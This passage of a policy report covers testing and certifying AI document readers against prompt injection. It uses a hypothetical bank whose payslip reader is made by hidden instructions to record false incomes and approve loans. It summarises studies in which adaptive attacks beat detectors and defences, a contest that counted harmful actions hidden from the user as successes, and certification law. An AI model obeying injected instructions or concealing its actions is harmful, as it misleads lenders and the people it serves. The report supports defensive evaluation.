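LNE begins with known attacks because they are quick to try and a success would answer the supervisor's question early. It puts each of 20 attack texts from published collections into 15 payslips, for a total of 300 attempts. Suppose all 300 fail, although the copy reads the clean payslips correctly.

If the attempts were independent and each had the same probability p of success, the probability of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

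(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n = 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound p on the true success rate is 0.99%. When every attempt fails, p is approximately 3 ÷ n. If the true rate were higher than 1%, 300 failures in a row would occur in fewer than one in 20 such tests. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success.

If a few attacks succeed, the tester replaces the 3 with 4.7 for one success, 6.3 for two, 7.8 for three and 10.5 for five. For example, two successes in 300 attempts give an observed rate of 0.7% and an upper bound of 2.1%.

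Small counts are also a poor basis for ranking products. When the automated attacker targeted models that operate a computer through its screen, 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 5 of 2,800 against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic treats the difference as noise, and a calculation supports this. If the two models were equally vulnerable, each of the seven successes would be equally likely to fall on either one, and a split of five to two or more uneven would occur 45% of the time.

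LNE's 300 attempts are not independent, however. A text that fails on one payslip will probably fail on the next, so the fifteenth repetition adds much less information than a new text would. Survey statisticians correct for this with the correlation ρ between attempts that use the same text. At ρ = 0, a repetition is worth as much as a new text, and at ρ = 1 it is worth nothing. With m attempts per text:

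effective number of attempts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 20 texts with 15 attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 300 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 37.5, so the 300 attempts count as about 38 independent ones. The formula for the upper bound then gives about 8%, eight times what LNE would have reported if it had ignored the repetition.

| Design of the test (300 attempts, no success) | Effective attempts at ρ = 0.5 | Upper bound |
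|---|---|---|
| 300 texts, one attempt each | 300 | 1% |
| 60 texts, 5 attempts each | 100 | 3% |
| 20 texts, 15 attempts each | about 38 | 8% |
| 5 texts, 60 attempts each | about 10 | 26% |

The correction is rough. When every attempt fails, the results contain no information about ρ, so LNE has to assume a value or estimate it by running the same texts on a deliberately weak reference reader. It should report the assumption and show how the bound changes if it is wrong. At ρ = 1, for example, only the 20 texts count, and the bound rises to 14%.

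Writing more texts helps only if they contain different ideas. LNE may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of one trick than from the original.

### Attacks designed for the system

Tests that use only known attacks can underestimate how vulnerable a system is, because the vendor has had time to prepare for those attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), by the American institute CAISI, describes tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated office with tools such as email and cloud storage. The strongest attack already in the test software hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK institute then developed new attacks for this model using a random part of the office tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking environments,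 which they were not designed for.

Much better models have since replaced that one, but later work confirms the point about method. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's rules. Most of the original evaluations had reported almost no successful attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, machine learning and a contest with more than 500 people, and succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

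Two of the defences tried to make the operator's instructions stand out from the rest of the text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones. Of the four separate detectors, which inspect text for signs of an attack, three let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks and the fourth let through 71%.

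One defence relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. The automated search still succeeded 76% of the time, and 95% once it accounted for how the check worked. This is a good reason to tell LNE's testers how the bank's safeguards work, even if the supervisor assumes that the broker does not know. The bank cannot be sure of keeping such details secret for years.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, so their results do not show what it would cost a loan broker to do the same. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But the supervisor should give the bank little credit for installing a detector until someone has tried to fool the detector and the document reader together.

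LNE also has to decide whether people or software should carry out the attacks. In the 2025 study, automated search succeeded in 69% of a selection of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. By 2026, automated attackers had improved a great deal. OpenAI reports that its attacker GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13% for people. The contest's organisers added GPT-5.1 partway through, so people had less time to attack it than they had for most other models, which may exaggerate the gap. Still, a laboratory that relies entirely on manual attacks is now likely to miss weaknesses that software would find.

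LNE sets aside 12 of its 25 days for this phase and uses both. The testers reserve a separate set of payslips for the final run and agree beforehand when to stop, so they can't end the search early after a convenient result or extend it until something works.

### What public contests add

A contest can have hundreds of people test the same models, which no national laboratory can afford to do for one bank. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a 2025 paper by Gray Swan and the UK institute, describes the largest such contest up to that time. Over a month, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. They made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which led a model to break its operator's rules.

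Attacks hidden in outside content, such as the payslip attack, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation. The organisers later tried the best attacks on 19 models. Most models broke the rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a more recent contest, which focused on hidden instructions. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and left no trace of it in the model's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

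These percentages are lower than in 2025, but they do not measure progress over the year because the scenarios, the definition of success and the counting method all changed. They also do not predict the rates a company would see in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action they had to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess. But participants could not adjust an attack after seeing the agent's replies in the same conversation, as a patient attacker might.

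The published confidence intervals are too narrow, for the same reason as with LNE's 20 texts. For agents that use software tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. This is about the width that the standard formula gives for 90,000 independent attempts. The attempts were not independent, because a small group of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results and many attempts reused the same idea.

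The contest's most useful finding for LNE is that attacks that had broken the most resistant model also succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on one of the weakest models never broke the most resistant one. A library of 50 attacks that defeated strong models is therefore more useful than one of thousands that defeated only weak models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that contests are particularly useful once models resist the known attacks, because fixed tests then stop finding weaknesses.

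Gray Swan now repeats the contest every few months and held the latest round in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by the AI company Reflection. A new public challenge with large prizes targets agents as companies deploy them. LNE should check the newest results before it selects its known attacks, even if it last selected a library only six months earlier.

### Repeated attempts

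A low success rate offers little protection if the attacker can try again. With k independent attempts and a success rate of p:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The 300 failures from the known attacks could not have ruled out such an attack even if they had been independent, since their upper bound was also about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that a broker with 100 applications has at most a 5% chance of success, LNE would need about 5,840 independent attempts without a success, and no human team can write that many different attacks in 25 days.

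In practice, attempts on the same target are correlated, so the formula can overstate the chance of at least one success. In its 2025 experiment, CAISI chose five harmful tasks and tried the attack on each 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% for at least one success in 25. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the average would have reached almost 100%. The attack evidently succeeded quickly on some tasks and failed almost every time on others.

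The broker needs only one good attack, even if the average attack fails. LNE should therefore calculate the risk for the best text it finds by trying that text repeatedly on new payslips.

Repeating an attack also helps correct both overestimates and underestimates of how well it works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, so a single success may have been partly luck. A text that fails once may also work on the fourth attempt. LNE can save time by trying every promising text five times and then testing only the best ones more extensively.

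### From the document reader to the loan

Suppose the testers produce 60 new texts in 12 days and try each on five payslips they have not used before. In 12 of the 300 attempts, the reader records a false income. The tax-notice check catches 11 of these and passes them to a clerk. In the remaining case, the system automatically approves a loan that it refused when LNE submitted the clean documents.

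The reader's observed failure rate is 4%. If the 300 attempts were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 7%. If results within each text have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 1% and 10%.

LNE then tries the text that obtained the loan on 100 further payslips. Seven are approved automatically, a rate of 7% with an interval from about 3% to 14%. Correlation between texts no longer matters, because this figure concerns only one text. LNE needs the new run because it picked the text for its success, and the earlier result of one approval in five attempts would have suggested a rate of 20%.

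A broker who used this text in ten applications would have a 52% chance of obtaining at least one loan. The chance is about 25% if the true rate is at the low end of the interval and about 78% if it is at the high end. Under the supervisor's decision rule, one automatic approval of this kind was already enough to order a correction of the system. The calculation helps the supervisor decide how urgent the order is.

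Testing the language model alone would have produced only the 4% figure. It would not have shown that the tax-notice check stopped most attacks, or that one text sometimes got past it.

Anthropic's results show that a safeguard can lower the average success rate of attacks without stopping a persistent attacker. When the company added a filter that inspects outside content for injected instructions, the strongest attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 56.87% to 12.80%. But the attacker still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, compared with 38 before. Such a filter helps the bank a lot if each broker can submit only a few applications, but much less if one broker can submit hundreds.

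Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty. Anthropic tested its strongest set of safeguards for browser-using models in 110 simulated environments, with ten attempts in each, and no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.3%, but with a correlation of 0.5 within each environment, it would be 1.5%. The testers had developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is good evidence that existing attacks fail, but an attacker who studied the new safeguards might do better.

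### Rating the harm

CAISI recommends reporting results for each harmful task separately, because an average can hide how often an agent carries out the most serious ones. Its five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom. An agent that nearly always sent the email and rarely attacked the files could have the same average as one that did the opposite.

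The bank's test has three outcomes to rate:

- The reader records a false income, and the tax-notice check exposes it. The bank loses a few minutes of a clerk's time.
- The false income leads to an automatic approval. The bank may lose the loan, and an applicant may end up with a debt they cannot repay.
- A hidden instruction makes the reader disclose another customer's data. LNE did not look for this, because the supervisor's question concerned only the income and the loan decision.

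Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), a white paper by French specialists in AI and security, separates ratings of an attack's impact from ratings of its technical ease. Impact covers availability, integrity, confidentiality and reliability, while ease covers the time, resources, expertise, knowledge and access the attacker needs. Certification schemes use similar factors to calculate a formal score for attack potential.

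LNE would rate the automatic approval as a serious loss of integrity. Specialists took 12 days to find the text, but anyone can then copy it in a minute. The copying time matters more if brokers share or sell their methods. LNE can therefore report both the effort to discover the attack and the effort to reuse it, and leave the supervisor to judge how likely brokers are to cooperate.

### Mathematical guarantees

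Some methods can prove that no attack of a certain kind will succeed. The best-known is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original input shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so most of the answers stay the same. If a large enough majority of the copies give the same answer, no small change to the input can alter the result.

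For noise that follows a normal distribution, the guaranteed distance R is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(q)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and q, which must exceed one half, is a lower bound on the leading answer's share of the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts q into a number of standard deviations. Suppose the bank adds noise with a standard deviation of 100 euros to an applicant's monthly income, and the scoring model refuses the loan in at least 97.7% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, so R is about 200 euros. If the other inputs stay the same, no change of less than about 200 euros in the recorded income can turn the refusal into an approval.

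The guarantee applies to the version of the model that uses the vote, not to the original model. It also depends on an estimate of q. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% risk that a given guarantee was wrong. A bank could do this for a small scoring model, but it would hardly be practical for a large language model that reads every page of an application.

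A more basic problem is that the payslip attack's hidden instruction adds 2,000 euros to the recorded income. A guarantee that covers changes of up to 200 euros does not apply to this attack, even if the proof is sound.

Distances between images lead to the same difficulty. In the 2019 paper, the smoothed model classified 49% of test images correctly with a guarantee against all changes up to a distance of 0.5. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, which are measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A faint line of print that changes 2,000 values by 0.1 each has a distance of √(2,000 × 0.01), or about 4.5, which is about nine times the guaranteed distance.

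Researchers have adapted the idea to text, for example by proving that an answer stays the same if an attacker changes no more than a few words. But an attacker can add a whole paragraph, which such a proof doesn't cover. A guarantee like this would also make a document reader useless, because the reader has to respond to small changes. If one digit turns an income of 2,100 euros into 2,700, the recorded income should change too.

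The design of the bank's system can provide a more useful guarantee. If the system took the income directly from a trusted tax record, no text in a payslip could alter the figure, however the language model responded to that text. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted content from controlling its actions. LNE would still have to check that the software follows the design and that nobody can tamper with the tax record.

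### What a failed attack can support

Even if every attack in a test fails, a better attacker could succeed later. Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can never prove that a defence is robust. At most, it can show that testers tried as hard as possible to break the defence and failed.

An upper bound of 1% applies only to attacks like those LNE tried, as if LNE had drawn them at random from a large set of similar attacks. Testers cannot sample from all possible attacks because nobody has a list of them. An attack that no tester has thought of may work every time, and repeating known attacks will not reveal it.

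If all the new texts had failed, LNE could still have made the narrower claim that its testers knew the bank's safeguards, read the logs, worked for 12 days and found no way to raise the recorded income. This claim would be useful because it would suggest that a broker with less skill and access would also struggle to do so. Many brokers would presumably choose an easier bank or go back to ordinary forgery.

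The supervisor should accept even this claim only if the testers could have found a weakness. LNE can show this by having them attack a reference reader whose weakness they have not been told about, or by listing their successes against comparable systems. The log of the ideas they tried also helps, because twelve days spent on one unsuccessful idea are much weaker evidence than twelve days spent on thirty.

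Skill can also spread from one attacker to many. In the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. For four of the groups, a single participant had written all the attacks. The average broker's ability may therefore matter less than whether one very able person sells a method to the others. The supervisor should treat a negative result as valid only as of the test date, and ask for a new test when a significant new class of attack appears.

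### Wording the findings

No test can establish that a system is secure against prompt injection. An attack success rate, such as 4%, is also incomplete unless the report defines what counts as an attempt and as a success. In the 2025 contest, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, but the published average is 12.7%, apparently because the organisers divided by user sessions rather than individual attempts.

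The report should also name the grader. *INFUSE* (2026), a collection of tests with hidden instructions, gives a success rate of 19.6% when a language model grades the runs and 15.4% when a fixed rule grades the same runs.

OpenAI gives a good example of how to report a result of zero. In one of its alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra never attacked a forbidden target that the company had planted. OpenAI explains that the test covered only two such targets, during unusually hard tasks, and does not establish how the model would behave in other settings. LNE can do the same by giving the count first, then the conditions, and then the claims that the count does not support.

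For the bank, the central paragraph of LNE's report could read as follows:

> From 6 March to 7 April 2028, LNE tested a copy of the bank's loan system, with the versions and settings listed in the annex. The bank confirmed that the copy matched the live service. The testers played a dishonest broker with an ordinary customer account, but they also knew the safeguards and could read the logs. They tried 20 published attack texts on 15 payslips each, and none changed the recorded income. If attempts with the same text have a correlation of 0.5, this result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 8% for similar attacks. The testers then spent 12 days writing 60 new texts and made 300 attempts with them. The system recorded a false income in 12 attempts (4%, 95% interval 1% to 10%, with the same correlation). The tax-notice check stopped 11 of these. In the other, the system automatically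 granted a loan that it had refused on the clean documents. The testers tried the text from that attempt on 100 further payslips and obtained seven more such loans (7%, 95% interval 3% to 14%). At that rate, a broker who submitted ten applications would have about an even chance of getting at least one loan. LNE considers the harm serious because others could reuse the text with almost no effort. LNE did not test for data leaks, poisoning or model theft, and used only documents in French. These findings apply to the tested version and do not show that other attacks would fail.

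## Choosing what a certificate covers and what legal effect it has

LNE wrote its report to answer one supervisor's question about one bank. A certificate is for people who did not commission the test, such as other banks considering buying the same document reader. Most of them will see only the certificate or its logo. Scheme designers therefore have to decide exactly what they are certifying, and legislators have to decide what a company gains by holding a certificate.

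### Five objects of certification

| Object | Evidence | What the holder may claim | What an attacker could still do to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | Policies, risk assessments, internal audits, interviews | The organisation manages its AI work under a recognised standard | Use a trick that the bank listed as a risk but never blocked |
| Development process (LNE) | Procedures and project records | The team builds and maintains AI under controlled procedures | Exploit a flaw that the team's own tests did not look for |
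| Product at a fixed version | Design documents, the software itself, attacks by a laboratory | This version, with these settings, resisted the stated attacker | Wait for an update, or find a better attack |
| Model | Attacks on the model, training records | The model resisted the stated attacks in the test setting | Exploit the way the bank connected the model to its other software |
| Running service | Logs, access rights, staff procedures, repeated tests | The operator met the requirements during the period audited | Strike after a change that nobody has checked yet |

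ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. It requires a policy, risk assessments, an assessment of the effects on people, clear responsibilities and regular internal checks. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation has to record which ones it applies and justify leaving out the rest. Auditors read these records and interview staff, but they don't test the AI system itself, for example by uploading a payslip. So the bank could have held a valid certificate when LNE's testers obtained seven loans with a single hidden text.

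The rules for certification bodies forbid certificate holders from putting this kind of mark on a product or suggesting that the product itself conforms. The bank may say that it manages AI under ISO/IEC 42001, but not that its credit scoring is certified. The certificate gives the supervisor modest evidence that someone at the bank is responsible for the risk and will review it after an incident.

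LNE has certified AI development processes since 2021. Its requirements cover design, development, evaluation and maintenance in service, so its auditors see more of the engineering than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would. At the bank, they would ask how the team tested the reader before release and what it did about the failures. A team can follow a sound process and still miss hidden instructions if nobody thought of them. If the bank held this certificate, LNE would have a conflict of interest in the supervisor's case, because a bad test result would cast doubt on its own audit. The supervisor might then prefer another laboratory to run the test.

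A product certificate is more relevant to the dishonest broker, because a laboratory can carry out the broker's attack. The certified product would have to include the upload page, both models, the tax-notice check and the loan software, and it would have to stay the same. If the vendor hosts the language model, the bank can't keep using the certified version unless the vendor agrees to keep it running. A bank that runs a downloaded open model on its own servers avoids this problem.

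Vendors may prefer to certify the model, since one evaluation could then serve every bank that uses it. But testing a model on its own leaves out the decision it supports, such as granting a loan, and the checks around it, such as comparing a tax notice with a payslip. The laboratory would have to invent a setting and a definition of harm, and the result would apply to a bank only as far as the bank's setting resembled the invented one. In LNE's test, for example, the reader failed far more often than the whole system. To check for poisoning, the laboratory would also need the vendor's training records, which vendors rarely show to outsiders.

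For a running service, auditors examine how the operator behaved over several months: who changed the settings, how quickly staff installed fixes and what they did about alerts. Unlike the other four, this kind of audit can cover whether anyone at the bank would notice forty similar applications from one broker. But auditors sample past records, and the vendor may change a default setting the week after they leave.

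A certificate for the assembled product would be the most useful for answering the supervisor's question about payslips, provided it also set conditions for later changes. The management and process certificates cover other matters, and the supervisor should not accept either as a substitute for a test.

### Two presumptions in the AI Act

A certificate, like a harmonised standard, can give a company a presumption of conformity, which the supervisor can rebut. If the bank had this presumption, the supervisor would need evidence against it, such as LNE's seven loans, before acting. Without the presumption, the bank has to show first that it complies.

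Under Article 40, an AI system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements to the extent that the standard covers them. This presumption doesn't require a certificate, because the provider can apply the standard and declare this itself. The harmonised standard for cybersecurity is still a draft.

Under Article 42(2), a high-risk AI system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity under an EU cybersecurity scheme whose reference is published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only as far as the certificate or statement covers those requirements. It does not extend to accuracy, which Article 15 also covers.

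The wording excludes most certificates a bank could buy today. The scheme must come from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which rules out ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, LNE's process certificate and purely French security certificates. The article also refers to AI systems, so a certificate for the vendor's language model alone would not give the bank a presumption for its loan system.

The presumption applies to the requirements only "as far as the certificate covers them". If a certificate stated that hidden instructions from an ordinary customer could not change the recorded income, the supervisor would have to presume that the bank met the part of Article 15 on altered outputs, at least against that attacker. The supervisor could still demand full proof that nobody had poisoned the archive of loan files.

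Under the Cybersecurity Act, a "statement of conformity" is a declaration by the maker, without an outside evaluation. A scheme may allow such statements at its lowest assurance level. If a future AI scheme did so, a bank could assess its own document reader and gain the presumption of conformity. The scheme's designers can prevent this by excluding self-assessment for high-risk systems.

### When an outside body has to assess the system

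Under Article 43, the bank assesses its own credit-scoring system and needs no certificate to put it into service. The bank might still want one for the presumption of conformity, or to reassure customers and insurers.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has approved. If the standards are still missing when the duties begin, all biometric providers will need a notified body. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the law on that product, which often requires an outside body.

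The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring and the Act's other listed uses through a delegated act, without a full new law. Notified bodies would then have more work and would need a method for testing document readers. Europe does not yet have such a method.

### The link with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and hardware sold in the EU. The European Commission gives 11 December 2027 as the date from which it fully applies, nine days after the AI Act's duties for credit scoring begin. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act is meant to spare makers from proving the same thing twice. It treats a product that is also a high-risk AI system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements on three conditions:

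- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements.
- The maker's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the Act's requirements.
- The maker's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

The third condition matters most. A manufacturer with good passwords, encrypted storage and timely updates would meet much of the first two, yet its product might follow any instruction written in a payslip. To meet the third, the manufacturer must also show in the declaration how it deals with poisoning, evasion and the rest of what Article 15 covers.

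The assessment usually follows the AI Act's procedure. But if the Cyber Resilience Act lists a product as important or critical and the AI Act would allow self-assessment, the cybersecurity part follows the Cyber Resilience Act's procedures, which can require assessment by an outside body.

The bank probably cannot use Article 12, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that a company supplies to others and the bank built its system for its own use. A software firm that sold the same system to ten banks could use Article 12. The supervisor may therefore see different paperwork for two nearly identical systems, and should ask the same question about payslips in both cases.

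### What the EU offers in late 2026

As of December 2026, the EU has no cybersecurity certification scheme made for AI. The main scheme in operation, the EUCC, certifies information and communications technology products using Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating product security. A maker could submit software that contains a learned model, but the laboratory would have no agreed European method for evaluating the AI part. A certificate that covered only the login page and the encryption would give almost no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

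ENISA is currently working on other subjects. It consulted on a draft scheme for digital identity wallets until 30 April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA launches consultation on EU digital wallet certification*. A second consultation, on managed security services (in which outside firms monitor and defend a client's network), ran from 24 July to 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union Agency for Cybersecurity opened consultation on draft cybersecurity certification scheme*. ENISA has also invited companies to join pilots that connect the EUCC with the Cyber Resilience Act. These pilots could eventually help makers of AI products, since they will show how far one evaluation can meet the requirements of two laws.

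On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act. According to the Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the existing certification framework has more potential than practical impact, and its first scheme, the EUCC, took nearly five years to arrive. Under the proposal, ENISA would have to deliver a draft scheme within 12 months of a detailed request, and the national authorities' opinion and the scheme's adoption would also have deadlines. Each scheme would have a formal maintenance procedure. ENISA could also write technical specifications that the Commission could refer to in a scheme.

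That last power could matter more for AI than the 12-month deadline. A scheme could set stable rules on who issues certificates and what they mean, while ENISA kept the list of attacks in a separate specification. Somebody would still have to decide whether a new specification applied to certificates already issued.

The proposal would also let schemes certify an organisation's "cyber posture", meaning its overall level of security. The European Commission presented the idea to member states in *EU cybersecurity certification of cyber posture* (2026). It considered making this certification mandatory for essential organisations but chose to keep it voluntary. A bank with such a certificate would have good evidence about its networks and staff, but the certificate, like an ISO/IEC 42001 one, would not cover payslips.

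AI systems are not a separate category of things that can be certified, so an AI scheme would have to treat them as ICT products, services or processes. That would work for the bank's loan system. It is less clear whether a model's downloadable weights count as a product, and a request for an AI scheme should settle this.

### How long an AI scheme would take

The revision is still under negotiation. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) records that member states welcomed a more efficient process in principle but questioned some deadlines. They also wanted a larger role throughout the process, which could slow it down again. Parliament provisionally plans a committee vote in January 2027 and a plenary vote in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). In early December 2026, governments were still removing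 major provisions. They reportedly dropped a power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks because they feared economic retaliation from China (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security*).

If the new law takes effect at the end of 2027 and the Commission requests an AI scheme the same day, ENISA could deliver a draft at the end of 2028, and adoption might follow in 2029. The EUCC began to apply about a year after it was adopted. On that schedule, the first AI certificates would appear around 2030, two years after the bank puts its system into service. The Commission could save time by requesting a scheme under the existing Act, but it would then have to use the procedure it criticises as too slow.

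The cloud scheme, known as the EUCS, is a reason to expect longer delays. Michallet and Garnier's *L'entreprise 5.0* (2026), a report for the French Senate, describes how it was meant to replace national schemes such as France's SecNumCloud and Germany's C5. ENISA published a first draft in December 2020. France, Italy and Spain wanted certified providers to be protected from foreign laws that could force them to hand over data, while Germany, the Netherlands and most other countries preferred a more flexible approach. This disagreement blocked the scheme in 2025. In January 2026 the Commission tried to end the dispute by limiting the scheme to cybersecurity and moving the question of Europe's own cloud capacity to a separate law. A final draft was still pending in February 2026, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification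 framework* (2026).

The cloud scheme stalled over politics, so its history does not prove that an AI scheme would take as long. The Commission now wants certification to address only technical risks, which would remove the main cause of the dispute. But the same governments could easily reopen that dispute for AI, because many European companies use American models that run on American companies' servers. The EUCC took nearly five years even though it built on decades of experience with Common Criteria. Evaluators of AI systems have no comparable experience, which is a technical problem that neither of the other two schemes had.

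### The UAE's national laboratory and mark

The United Arab Emirates has moved faster. Its Cyber Security Council oversees a National AI Test and Validation Lab in Abu Dhabi, which tests models, agents and applications for government bodies and companies before deployment. According to Digital Watch's *UAE launches national AI security lab for certification and cyber resilience*, the tests cover prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, the supply chain, model robustness and agent behaviour. Systems that pass receive a national certification mark.

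The laboratory is already operating, and it tests for the attack that worries the bank's supervisor. Developers based in the UAE can also apply before they release a product, so they may find out about a flaw while it is still cheap to repair.

The criteria are less reassuring. The laboratory also measures compliance with four international frameworks, which differ greatly in kind. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an auditor can check. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attack techniques, the American AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, and the OWASP lists describe common weaknesses in applications. A catalogue has no pass mark, so the council has to set its own thresholds. Its launch announcement gave no figure for how much an attacker may achieve before a system fails.

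The technology in the UAE's national lab for certifying AI models comes from companies with an interest in the market. Inc. Arabia's *UAE Cyber Security Council Unveils First National Lab To Certify AI Models* names the American company Cisco, the UAE company Open Innovation AI and the local IT provider Emircom as partners. Cisco supplies computing infrastructure with Nvidia processors, Open Innovation AI supplies the software that manages the work, and both supply security tools for the test attacks. A developer that already uses one of these suppliers' defences might do better in the tests, because the attacks and defences could come from the same research. The council could check for this by having an unrelated laboratory retest some certified systems.

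Speed creates a different risk, which is promising more than the tests can support. The partners expect to analyse at least tens of thousands of agents a year, which is possible only if software does most of the testing. Automated tests can find the weakest systems, but they cannot support the council chairman's claim that the laboratory will ensure that every AI agent in the economy is "secure, trustworthy, and aligned with our national policies".

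If the bank's vendor held the UAE mark, the supervisor could ask for the underlying report and perhaps save a few days of testing. The mark would give the bank no presumption under EU law.

### Appia and other private or Asian schemes

In June 2026, a group of companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Arm, Siemens and Ericsson set up the Appia foundation under the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Le Monde Informatique's *La fondation Appia évalue la conformité réglementaire des IA* reports that Appia will write modular specifications in two parts. One will help a company work out which requirements apply to it, and the other will cover how to assess them. Appia stresses that the specifications are not standards, although some of its criteria may later become standards.

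Such a specification could help where the law and the standards are vague. If ten banks used the same definition of a successful payslip attack, the supervisor could compare their results. The foundation also wants academics and government representatives on an advisory board. However, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would help write the criteria by which others assess the AI systems they sell. An advisory board can object to a lenient criterion, but the founders may still adopt it. A European regulator can use the specifications as a starting point as long as it defines its own attacker and limits, particularly because meeting the specifications creates no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

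Asian governments have mostly extended existing arrangements. In 2025, Singapore's cybersecurity agency added AI security to its two existing marks for organisations. Holders can say that they manage the security of their AI tools, which is close to what an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows. South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association introduced a voluntary certificate of AI trustworthiness in 2023. It covers the AI product or service itself, but security is only one of several subjects, so a buyer cannot learn from the title alone whether anyone tested the product by attacking it.

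The United States has no federal certification scheme for AI security, and private bodies have filled some of the gap. HITRUST, which grew out of American health care, began offering an AI security certificate in 2024 as an addition to its existing assessments. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published a standard for AI agents that includes technical tests at least every three months and is linked to insurance. An insurer that accepts a weak certificate may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to demand serious tests. But it would probably care more about losses that lead to claims than about an applicant who ends up with an unaffordable loan.

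### A separate AI scheme or a supplement

Europe could create an AI scheme from scratch, as the UAE has done, or add AI requirements to the EUCC. A separate scheme could focus on what makes AI systems unusual, such as training data, frequent updates and behaviour that nobody can derive from the design. It could also cover hosted services, which the EUCC does not. Buyers would find an AI certificate easier to recognise than an annex to a general one.

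But most of the bank's system is ordinary software. A laboratory that certified only the AI would have to assume that the login page, the database and the access rights were secure, but an attacker who could change the database would not need a hidden instruction. If the bank needed two certificates, it would pay twice for some of the work, and each laboratory might assume that the other had checked the connection between the reader and the loan software.

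A supplement to the EUCC would use existing laboratories, certification bodies and supervisory authorities. ENISA publishes technical documents that support the EUCC, and a December 2025 amendment changed the rules on these documents, on series of related products and on keeping certificates valid. An AI document in the same collection could set out how laboratories should treat training data, run attacks designed for the system and report success rates. It could probably appear years before a new scheme.

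The supplement would suit a document reader sold in numbered versions, but it would suit the bank's own system less well, particularly if the vendor hosts the model and changes it every month. Common Criteria evaluators also expect the developer to explain how each security function works. The vendor can explain a filter but cannot fully explain why its model ignores one hidden instruction and follows another.

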